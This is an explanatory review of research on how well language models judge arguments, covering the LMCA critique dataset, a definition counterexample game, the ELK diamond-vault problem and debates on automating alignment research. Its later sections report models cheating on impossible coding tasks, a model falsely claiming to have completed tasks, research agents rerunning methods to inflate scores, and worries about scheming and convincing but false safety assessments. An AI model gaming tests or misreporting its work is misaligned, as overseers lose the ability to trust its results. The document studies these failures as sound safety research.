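The dataset contains 442 positions and 951 critiques of them. A position is a text that defends a view, and can be a paragraph or a long essay. The topics include AI safety, decision theory (the study of rational choice), ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Most positions come from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and people wrote the rest.

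Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. One of them, centrality, measures how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false. Suppose that under some position, Z is true if either X or Y is, and X and Y have independent chances of 50%, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because if X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%.

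Strength measures how far a critique succeeds against the claims it attacks. Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of the position. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a central one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product.

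One example in their instructions starts from the position that AI can remember everything and that this makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that a perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that has one. The reply's strength is fairly high because it is effective against the claim it attacks, but its centrality is very low because the position was only that such agents are potentially dangerous.

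Correctness is scored separately from strength and centrality. Adding nine bad arguments to a critique with one argument that refutes the position doesn't change the product of strength and centrality, but it greatly lowers the correctness score. Other scales measure clarity, irrelevant material, and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. The overall score starts from strength times centrality and then takes the other scales into account. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 overall if the critique is unclear, rambling and full of errors. Appeals to authority and general complaints that the position fails to justify its claims earn no credit for strength.

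### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can prove a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to do exactly that:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that other people do.

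Another critique, which the same experts scored 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00, places the fault in premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then her moral beliefs are true, so premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, and the experts gave both the maximum score for centrality. A judge that looked only at the conclusion, or at whether the critique addressed an important point, could not tell them apart.

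Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.9, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It wrote in its reasoning that premise 1 describes a belief, which defeats the critique, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content." Models made a similar mistake in *Tampered ML* when they noticed a flaw in an experiment and explained it away.

This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, because Opus 4 reached the wrong conclusion without much thought. Models given worked examples in the prompt reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

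### How often models rank critiques wrongly

Cooper and colleagues compared models on pairs of critiques of the same position. A model receives no penalty if it ranks a pair in the same order as the expert. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two overall scores, and if it rates the critiques equally, the penalty is half that difference. Ranking a worthless critique above an excellent one therefore carries a much larger penalty than reversing two that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43.

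Over 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090. Random scores had a loss of 0.173. Since random scores get half of the comparisons wrong, the expert's two scores must differ by about 0.35 on average. GPT-5's loss is 23% of that, so it got roughly 23% of the comparisons wrong when each is weighted by the difference between the expert's scores. Some small models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance.

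These figures measure how well a model ranks critiques, not how accurate its scores are. Only a few of the leading models had a lower mean squared error than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. Squared error is harsh on models that give extreme scores, since it penalizes one large error much more than several small ones. But accurate scores matter to someone who uses a model to decide whether a single objection is serious.

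Extended reasoning, in which a model thinks at length before it answers, made little difference. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
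| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Every difference in the table is smaller than the uncertainty in each figure, about 0.02 either way. Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that companies train models to reason at length mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophical questions.

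Another possible reason is that the models wrote out an analysis even without extended reasoning. Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs about Aunt Dahlia before giving its overall score. The table therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a later project with the same dataset, compares models' performance with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 had a loss of 0.065 when it gave a score immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, had a loss of 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. This test used only a small part of the dataset, so its losses are not comparable with those in the table, and the differences could be partly due to chance.

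### Recognizing the writer instead of the argument

Some of the models' success may come from recognizing the style of a critique's author rather than following the argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. Except in some early cases, the experts rated critiques without seeing who had written them, but they could often tell when a model had.

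Qwen 3.6-27B had the opposite problem and scored bad critiques higher when a model had written them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports Qwen's scores for 100 critiques that the experts had scored at 0.1 or below. The average was 0.72 for the 58 written by models and 0.62 for the 42 written by humans. Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones.

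Fluent, confident prose may have misled Qwen. But Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because earlier model judges had disagreed about them or rated them highly, so the bad critiques in the dataset were more likely than usual to fool a model.

The researchers then trained Qwen on a few hundred of the expert ratings. On critiques it had not seen, the trained model closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, and it no longer gave any of the 100 bad critiques a score of 0.9 or higher. Longer training cut the loss from 0.111 to 0.053 on the one split of the data where they tried it.

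The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't just learned to react to particular phrases. It could still be relying on other superficial signs that survive rewording, such as the kinds of points that models tend to make.

Such a large improvement from so little data suggests that Qwen could already follow many of the arguments but applied the wrong standards. It may also have learned one person's standards, because Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the original dataset. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, and the other four raters each rated 130 or fewer. The ranking losses in the original study also use Cooper's ratings as the answer key. She rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best model judges, which may have brought the key slightly closer to the models' ratings.

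### Newer models and arguments about AI safety

By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques and was called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combined it with two other tests. One checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The other has multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about how a model should act when it interacts with copies of itself.

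Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the combined index, with 73.6 out of 100. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 91, because the expert ratings contain some noise. Leading models' scores have risen steadily since late 2024. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2.

LMCA makes up only 60% of the index, so the index doesn't directly show how well Opus 5 judges arguments. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it would need that to reach 73.6 on the index even with perfect scores on the other two tests. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, an LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is 85, and the best models were still well below it in August.

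The published LMCA scores combine all topics, so they provide little evidence about AI safety in particular. When the team first offered the data to other researchers, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory. The team planned to add more, and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists theoretical alignment and AI safety strategy among the areas Oesterheld's research is meant to measure.

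A model's performance can differ greatly between related subjects. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the multiple-choice questions on decision theory correctly, but no model came close to the ceiling on LMCA. Some of that difference comes from the format, because a multiple-choice question has a definite answer.

No published study appears to have directly tested how well models criticize alignment proposals, which would mean having them write objections and asking experts which ones succeed. *TASTE* used safety proposals, but the models only had to predict which one a researcher would prefer. LMCA includes arguments about AI safety, but the models only score critiques that someone else has written.

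A method from Cooper and colleagues could fill this gap. One model writes a new critique of a position in the dataset, and a second model scores it using the instructions for raters and the expert scores of existing critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues describe these scores as fairly accurate but give no figures, and the index doesn't yet include this test.

Other researchers have used LMCA to check for side effects of training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that training models to avoid gambles with money and other resources left their ability to judge arguments largely unchanged.

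### Counterexamples to definitions

Judging an objection is easier to study when the objection is to a definition, because a single real exception refutes it. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what one owes. Socrates asks whether it would be just to return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a language model wrote a counterexample to a definition, another copy revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. A counterexample was valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded it, and invalid if the definition already handled it correctly or if the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant.

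Five people judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written in the first few rounds, without knowing which round each came from. The judges were the philosopher Drucker, the linguist Mahowald, and three graduate students in philosophy. On average they accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%.

One definition described a game as an activity done for fun. Opus 4.5 gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and everyone agreed that poker is still a game. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't consider such play a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, citing what developmental psychologists and game theorists supposedly say.

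Five people judging 60 counterexamples makes 300 human verdicts, each of which can be compared with Opus 4.5's verdict on the same item. Drucker and Mahowald report that Opus 4.5 accepted a counterexample that the person rejected in 96 of these comparisons, and that the reverse happened in 12. The other numbers follow from the two acceptance rates:

| | Person accepted | Person rejected | Total |
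|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus 4.5 rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

If the human verdicts are right, Opus 4.5 recognized 88% of the real flaws in the definitions but also accepted 47% of the false objections, for a balanced accuracy of about 70%. When it accepted a counterexample, the person agreed only 47% of the time.

Opus 4.5 was judging counterexamples it had written, which may have made it more lenient. The test doesn't show whether a different model would have been stricter. But a model that checks its own objections before showing them to a user is also judging its own work, and in this test that check would have removed only about half of the bad ones.

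### Repairing definitions that may not be broken

Opus 4.5 accepted fewer counterexamples as the definitions got longer. In games against itself, it accepted 69% of the counterexamples to the original definitions, 42% to 50% in the next two rounds, and 17% to 30% in the sixth to tenth rounds. Giving the model the full history of earlier counterexamples and repairs made almost no difference.

In a longer version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5, again the judge, accepted 48% of the counterexamples at the start and 9% at the end. No human checked the later rounds. Drucker and Mahowald treat Opus 4.5's figures as upper limits because it was much more lenient than people in the early rounds. But it must have become stricter later, because if it still accepted 47% of bad counterexamples, it could not have accepted only 9% overall.

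Although valid counterexamples became less common, Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose only modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. Meanwhile, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and many became lists of special cases.

The instructions help explain this. In every round, one model had to produce a case that the definition got wrong, and another had to revise the definition in response. When no good counterexample remained, or the first model couldn't find one, the second still revised the definition to fix a nonexistent problem. A researcher who keeps asking a model for objections, and revises an argument after each one, could similarly make the argument longer without improving it.

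Some definitions also repeatedly gained and lost the same requirement. In an average ten-round game, the definition of "expert" changed about four times on whether an expert must understand the principles of a subject, and not just know a lot about it. By contrast, nearly every definition of "to forgive" required giving up resentment.

Some concepts were easier to attack than others. Opus 4.5 accepted 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" but only 12% of those to definitions of "mistake", and such differences were fairly consistent across games. Models may do better with concepts such as lying and knowledge because philosophers have written so much about them. The test doesn't separate this effect from real differences in how hard the concepts are to define.

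### What experts disagree about

The people who judged the counterexamples often disagreed. On average, two of them gave the same verdict 68% of the time, compared with about 56% if each had accepted 32% of the counterexamples at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. It is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Between pairs of people, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of 0.27. Between Opus 4.5 and each person, it averaged 0.33, and between Opus 4.5 and the majority verdict, it was 0.42. So although Opus 4.5 accepted more counterexamples than people did, it agreed with a given person about as well as another person did.

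In one case, five people disagreed about a counterexample to the definition of "to accuse" as saying that someone did something wrong. A mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered this. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, which the mother does, or saying that the thing was wrong, which she does not.

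Cooper and colleagues' raters agreed more closely with one another than with GPT-5. The researchers measured disagreement as roughly the average distance between two sets of scores on the 0-to-1 scales, with half of the weight on the overall score. On the critiques that both Emery Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. The results for two other raters were similar, with the experts' disagreement with Cooper about two-thirds to three-quarters as large as GPT-5's.

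They also tested whether discussion would settle disagreements. Four people rated the same 52 critiques independently, and two others rated some of them. The raters then met for seven to eight hours, under instructions to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Depending on the rater, scores differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's scores differed from the same average by 0.169, though the comparison slightly favors the humans because their scores are part of the average.

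Most of the large disagreements between raters came from different readings of the position or critique, or from different views on how much detail a critic has to supply. Opposing views about the conclusion were less of an obstacle. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. Vague critiques were hard to judge because an expert who knows a good objection may give credit to a critique that only points towards it. The raters found this especially difficult with model-written critiques, some of which seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed that the model hadn't understood it.

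Raters also have to decide whether a position already accounts for an objection. One position is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic mix, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. One critique of it is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the critique may only mention a drawback they have already accepted. But the position includes no argument that the benefits outweigh that drawback.

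Discussion also failed to settle the raters' disagreement about a critique that appeals to intuition. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it would be odd to say that someone born without legs is free to walk but someone whose government removed their legs at birth is not. The critique's overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. The raters understood the argument the same way but differed in how convincing they found the comparison.

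## How far skill with proofs and papers carries over to alignment arguments

No published study appears to have tested models as critics of alignment proposals, so any estimate of their skill has to come from tests on other kinds of text. How much those tests reveal depends on how closely an alignment argument resembles a proof or an empirical paper. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out one such argument in unusual detail.

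### A proposal and its counterexample

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan can produce a good video by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor could forecast that video accurately only if its internal calculations somehow reflected the tampering or the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

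The first proposal is to train the reporter on situations simple enough that people are sure of the right answers, and hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

The counterexample is a reporter called the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video instead of translating the predictor's information into plain answers. People are always right about the training examples, so the human simulator gives the same answers as an honest reporter and scores the same. But when a plan fools the people watching, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people had mislabelled even a few training examples, training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

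Suppose a language model reads the proposal and returns four objections:

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter that predicts what people would believe gets the same training score as an honest one | Decisive | Nothing in the training favours the honest reporter |
| The reporter is unnecessary, because more cameras would reveal any tampering | Already answered | Christiano and colleagues reply that a capable enough AI might fool all the cameras |
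| The proposal doesn't specify the size of the reporter or the number of training examples | Pedantic | The human simulator is a problem whatever these details are |
| The reporter would give a wrong answer if the predictor had missed the tampering too | Mistaken | The goal is only to report what the predictor has worked out |

All four could sound equally expert. To dismiss the complaint about missing details, a judge has to see that the details wouldn't help. To dismiss the objection about tampering that the predictor missed, the judge has to remember what the reporter is for.

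The verdicts also depend on the standard of proof. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. The equal scores show only that training could produce the human simulator. Someone looking for a method that usually works might call the same objection serious but not decisive.

The same disagreement affects the objection that the counterexample assumes a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, while real AI systems are much messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that the case only has to be possible, and that they don't expect messiness to make an honest reporter easier to train. A reader who rejects the worst-case standard may not consider the objection answered.

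### What a proof checker can rely on

Mathematicians give a term one definition and keep to it. In the vault example, the hardest word to define is "know". Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to clear cases, in which the AI understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it has enough information to tell that the answer is wrong. Their argument is therefore easier to check than a claim that a system is "safe" with no account of what would count as unsafe. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with ambiguous mathematical statements suggests that models may not notice when a definition is missing.

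A reader can also list a proof's premises. Authors leave some out, and proofs written by AI often rely on premises that nobody has proved, but the reader can ask for the missing proof or source. An alignment argument may rest on a prediction about a system that nobody has built, such as that an AI trained to answer honestly about simple situations will also answer honestly about complex ones. Stating this premise helps, but a checker still can't look up whether it is true.

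A proof can be checked one step at a time once someone has written down what each step assumes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this works as well for safety research. Their paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a more advanced one is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could disagree even about this small piece of a larger safety argument. Splitting the argument up is useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

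An argument can also fail even when every piece is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper would always report a favourable result if the AI were not scheming and half the time if it were. If the results were independent, ten favourable ones would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

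Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would report favourable results even if the AI were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. A model that checked each paper separately could find no mistakes and still leave the reader with an estimate about 90 times too low.

Mathematicians who disagree about a step in a proof can add detail until one of them concedes, and if needed they can write the step in Lean. Christiano and colleagues try to reproduce this process with a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a case where it fails. The builder can demand more detail and try to show that the case is inconsistent or that the method would succeed in it. Like a mathematician writing an informal proof, either side may omit details only if it could supply them when challenged.

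The game didn't settle every dispute. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, the judges gave a prize to each proposal they thought overcame every counterexample listed so far, and 32 proposals won. The judges still had to make "many fuzzy judgment calls", and their standards changed slightly halfway through. Some proposals were hard to judge because they failed on a counterexample that had the same structure as a published one but was not technically the same.

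Experiments can settle disputes that arguments can't. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. An 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because releasing a powerful AI to test whether it is safe could be catastrophic.

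Developers can train a proof checker on thousands of solutions that experts have graded or Lean has verified, but there is no comparable collection for alignment arguments. Qwen improved after training on a few hundred of Cooper and colleagues' ratings, which suggests that the collection may not need to be huge. But the ratings have to be right, because if the raters share a blind spot, training teaches a model to produce arguments that look right to people with that blind spot.

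Much alignment research is experimental, and the findings on machine-learning papers should carry over to it fairly well, because a wrong formula or an unfair comparison is the same mistake whether the paper is about image recognition or deception. Models are weaker at checking the step from an experiment's results to a claim about future systems. On MathErrataBench, most models missed most overclaims, even when they had a theorem to compare the text against.

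### When nothing in the text is wrong

Someone could defend the first proposal for the vault by saying that people can label the simple situations correctly, that the reporter has access to everything the predictor has worked out, and that an honest reporter would get a perfect score in training. All three statements are true, but they leave out the proposal's flaw, which is that the human simulator would get a perfect score too.

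A proof that skips a case contains a step that doesn't follow, so a careful reader of that step can find the gap. A valid proof also stays valid whatever else turns out to be true. In contrast, one more true fact can reverse the conclusion of an argument that an alignment method will probably work. A checker of such an argument therefore has to consider facts the author never mentioned, and there is no complete list of them.

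In a later proposal, which won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes, Sam Marks suggested that the reporter should be continuous. The center illustrates this with a robber who puts a screen showing fake footage in front of the camera, working faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. An honest reporter gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a missing diamond on the ninth and a safe one on the tenth. Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

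The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly. Rereading the story about the robber would not be enough to find this counterexample, because a critic has to invent a different kind of predictor.

Omissions also occur in ordinary science. In the LessWrong comments on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader described looking up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader thought the lower figure actually measured how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiment would produce the same number, because the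 measurement was accurate. The mistake was an unstated assumption that the chemicals leave the gap mainly by reabsorption.

That commenter worried more about models overlooking problems than about false alarms. A person can usually check whether a consideration the model names matters, but has nothing to check when the model replies that nothing is missing. The commenter had seen models praise an idea without mentioning that it rested on a basic confusion. This is one person's experience with older models, but the tests of newer ones don't rule out the same problem, and every system in Litvak's test also failed on deleted text.

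People miss important considerations too. Most of the 197 proposals explored approaches the center's researchers had already considered, but several contained ideas or counterexamples new to them. A fair standard for a model might be missing no more than a human expert would.

The vault problem would be a poor test of whether a model meets that standard. The human simulator has been public since 2021, so a model that names it could be recalling it from training data. A better test would use proposals with known but unpublished counterexamples. Researchers could count how often a model finds the known counterexample and have experts judge any others it raises.

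### One thousand objections

A model that can't find every flaw might still help by sorting objections that other models have written. The closest available figures come from the Counterexample Game, in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged counterexamples to definitions. It accepted 88% of those that people accepted and 47% of those that people rejected.

Suppose Opus 4.5 judged 1,000 objections to an alignment argument with the same accuracy, and 100 of them were sound. It would accept 88 of the sound objections and 423 of the 900 unsound ones. About 17% of the 511 accepted objections would be sound, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. A researcher who read only the accepted objections would have about half as many to read but would miss 12 sound ones.

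This is only an illustration. The result changes a great deal with the share of sound objections and with the share of unsound ones that the model accepts. These figures all assume that it still accepts 88% of the sound ones:

| Sound objections among the 1,000 | Unsound objections accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted objections that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 511 | 17% |
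| 100 | 20% | 268 | 33% |
| 100 | 5% | 133 | 66% |
| 300 | 47% | 593 | 45% |

The true figure could be worse than 17% because an objection to an alignment argument, unlike a counterexample to a definition, can be true but barely matter. The sorting also cannot reveal a decisive objection that no model produced.

It could be better because Opus 4.5 is about a year old, and later models have done better at judging arguments. Opus 4.5 may also have been lenient towards its own counterexamples. Since the human judges often disagreed, some of the 47% may have been good objections that a particular judge rejected.

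A researcher could also ask the model to rank the objections instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Drucker and Mahowald had Opus 4.5 and the human judges rate each counterexample's importance from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (a fundamental flaw). The model's ratings correlated with the human consensus at 0.59. Such ratings are far from reliable, but they could move some of the sound objections nearer the top of the list.

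### The debate over automating conceptual research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is "number-go-up" research, which aims to improve a measured score. Next is normal science (he includes mathematics), where experiments and proofs provide strong checks. The hardest is conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the far future and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

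Research that needs new concepts isn't necessarily conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. He thinks much of alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to evaluate it even when AI does most of the work. AI could then run many experiments on how to get reliable help with the conceptual part, such as tests of when skills learned on easy questions carry over to hard ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve these problems, because the same problems affect the automation of other sciences.

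He acknowledges that AI help with evaluation may have limits. Average online crowd workers, for example, probably could not evaluate new research in string theory even with AI assistance. The commercial solutions might also arrive too late, after AI has sped up the development of more powerful AI.

Checking an idea is often easier than having it, which is one reason for optimism. If people can recognize a good insight, they can reward models for producing more. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter with the neurotransmitter example objected that rewarding the insights a model produces doesn't show how many it misses. Carlsmith replied that, unless the model is deliberately withholding insights, the problem looks much like getting a model to suggest a better neural network design, which researchers can test by checking whether it improves training. The commenter roughly agreed, but expected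 that if training failed to make AI good at conceptual work, it would also leave AI weak at ordinary science.

The evidence on whether checking is easier differs between fields. Checking seemed easier for the mathematical proofs that Nie and colleagues tested, but Opus 4.5 could not reliably check its own counterexamples. The advantage may depend on having something firm to check against, such as a definition or a calculation.

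Another commenter argued that the field matters less than whether anyone can verify progress in it. A scientist who understands a problem can keep gathering evidence until even the sceptics have to concede, the commenter said, while a bad idea in philosophy can survive indefinitely because its supporters never face such evidence. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, and said that experiments and formal methods are among its main sources.

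Some researchers think the contrast between alignment and other fields is overstated. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that many fields struggle to verify the value of their work and depend on conceptual breakthroughs, although these problems may be worse in AI safety. If so, models that become good critics in other sciences should also be more useful in alignment. But in most fields a mistaken theory does limited damage before someone corrects it, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with mistakes that people may discover only after releasing a dangerous AI.

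Bowkis and colleagues focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They argue that AI could produce a convincing but false safety assessment on such tasks without intending to deceive. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI can also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, a research agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

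Using more AI reviewers might not solve this, because models with similar training can miss the same kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 tended to miss the same errors each time it checked a proof, which supports this concern.

The evidence for the strongest version of the argument is limited. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These failures show that models sometimes put appearing to succeed ahead of being right. But researchers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They mainly worry that errors will become harder to catch as AI takes on work that people can't evaluate. They propose testing this by having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

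### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 as part of Anthropic's fellowship program. The agents worked on ten known problems in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and making up unsupported facts. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods and sharing their results.

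The agents had to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once, without a significant loss of general ability. For all ten problems, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas. Giving an agent a human idea to start from didn't help it.

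The comparison with people was uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported as the best came from those 39 attempts.

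This is strong evidence that AI can do what Carlsmith calls number-go-up research. It is much weaker evidence that AI can judge arguments, because the benchmarks determined which methods had worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because benchmarks could score the results, and they give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper with a narrower title, warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research of that kind.

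People still had to decide what the benchmarks measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. The choice mattered because methods that agents developed using only one benchmark did not generalize, so a low score for deception on one test did not mean that the model had become more honest elsewhere. The agents never had to choose the benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad one.
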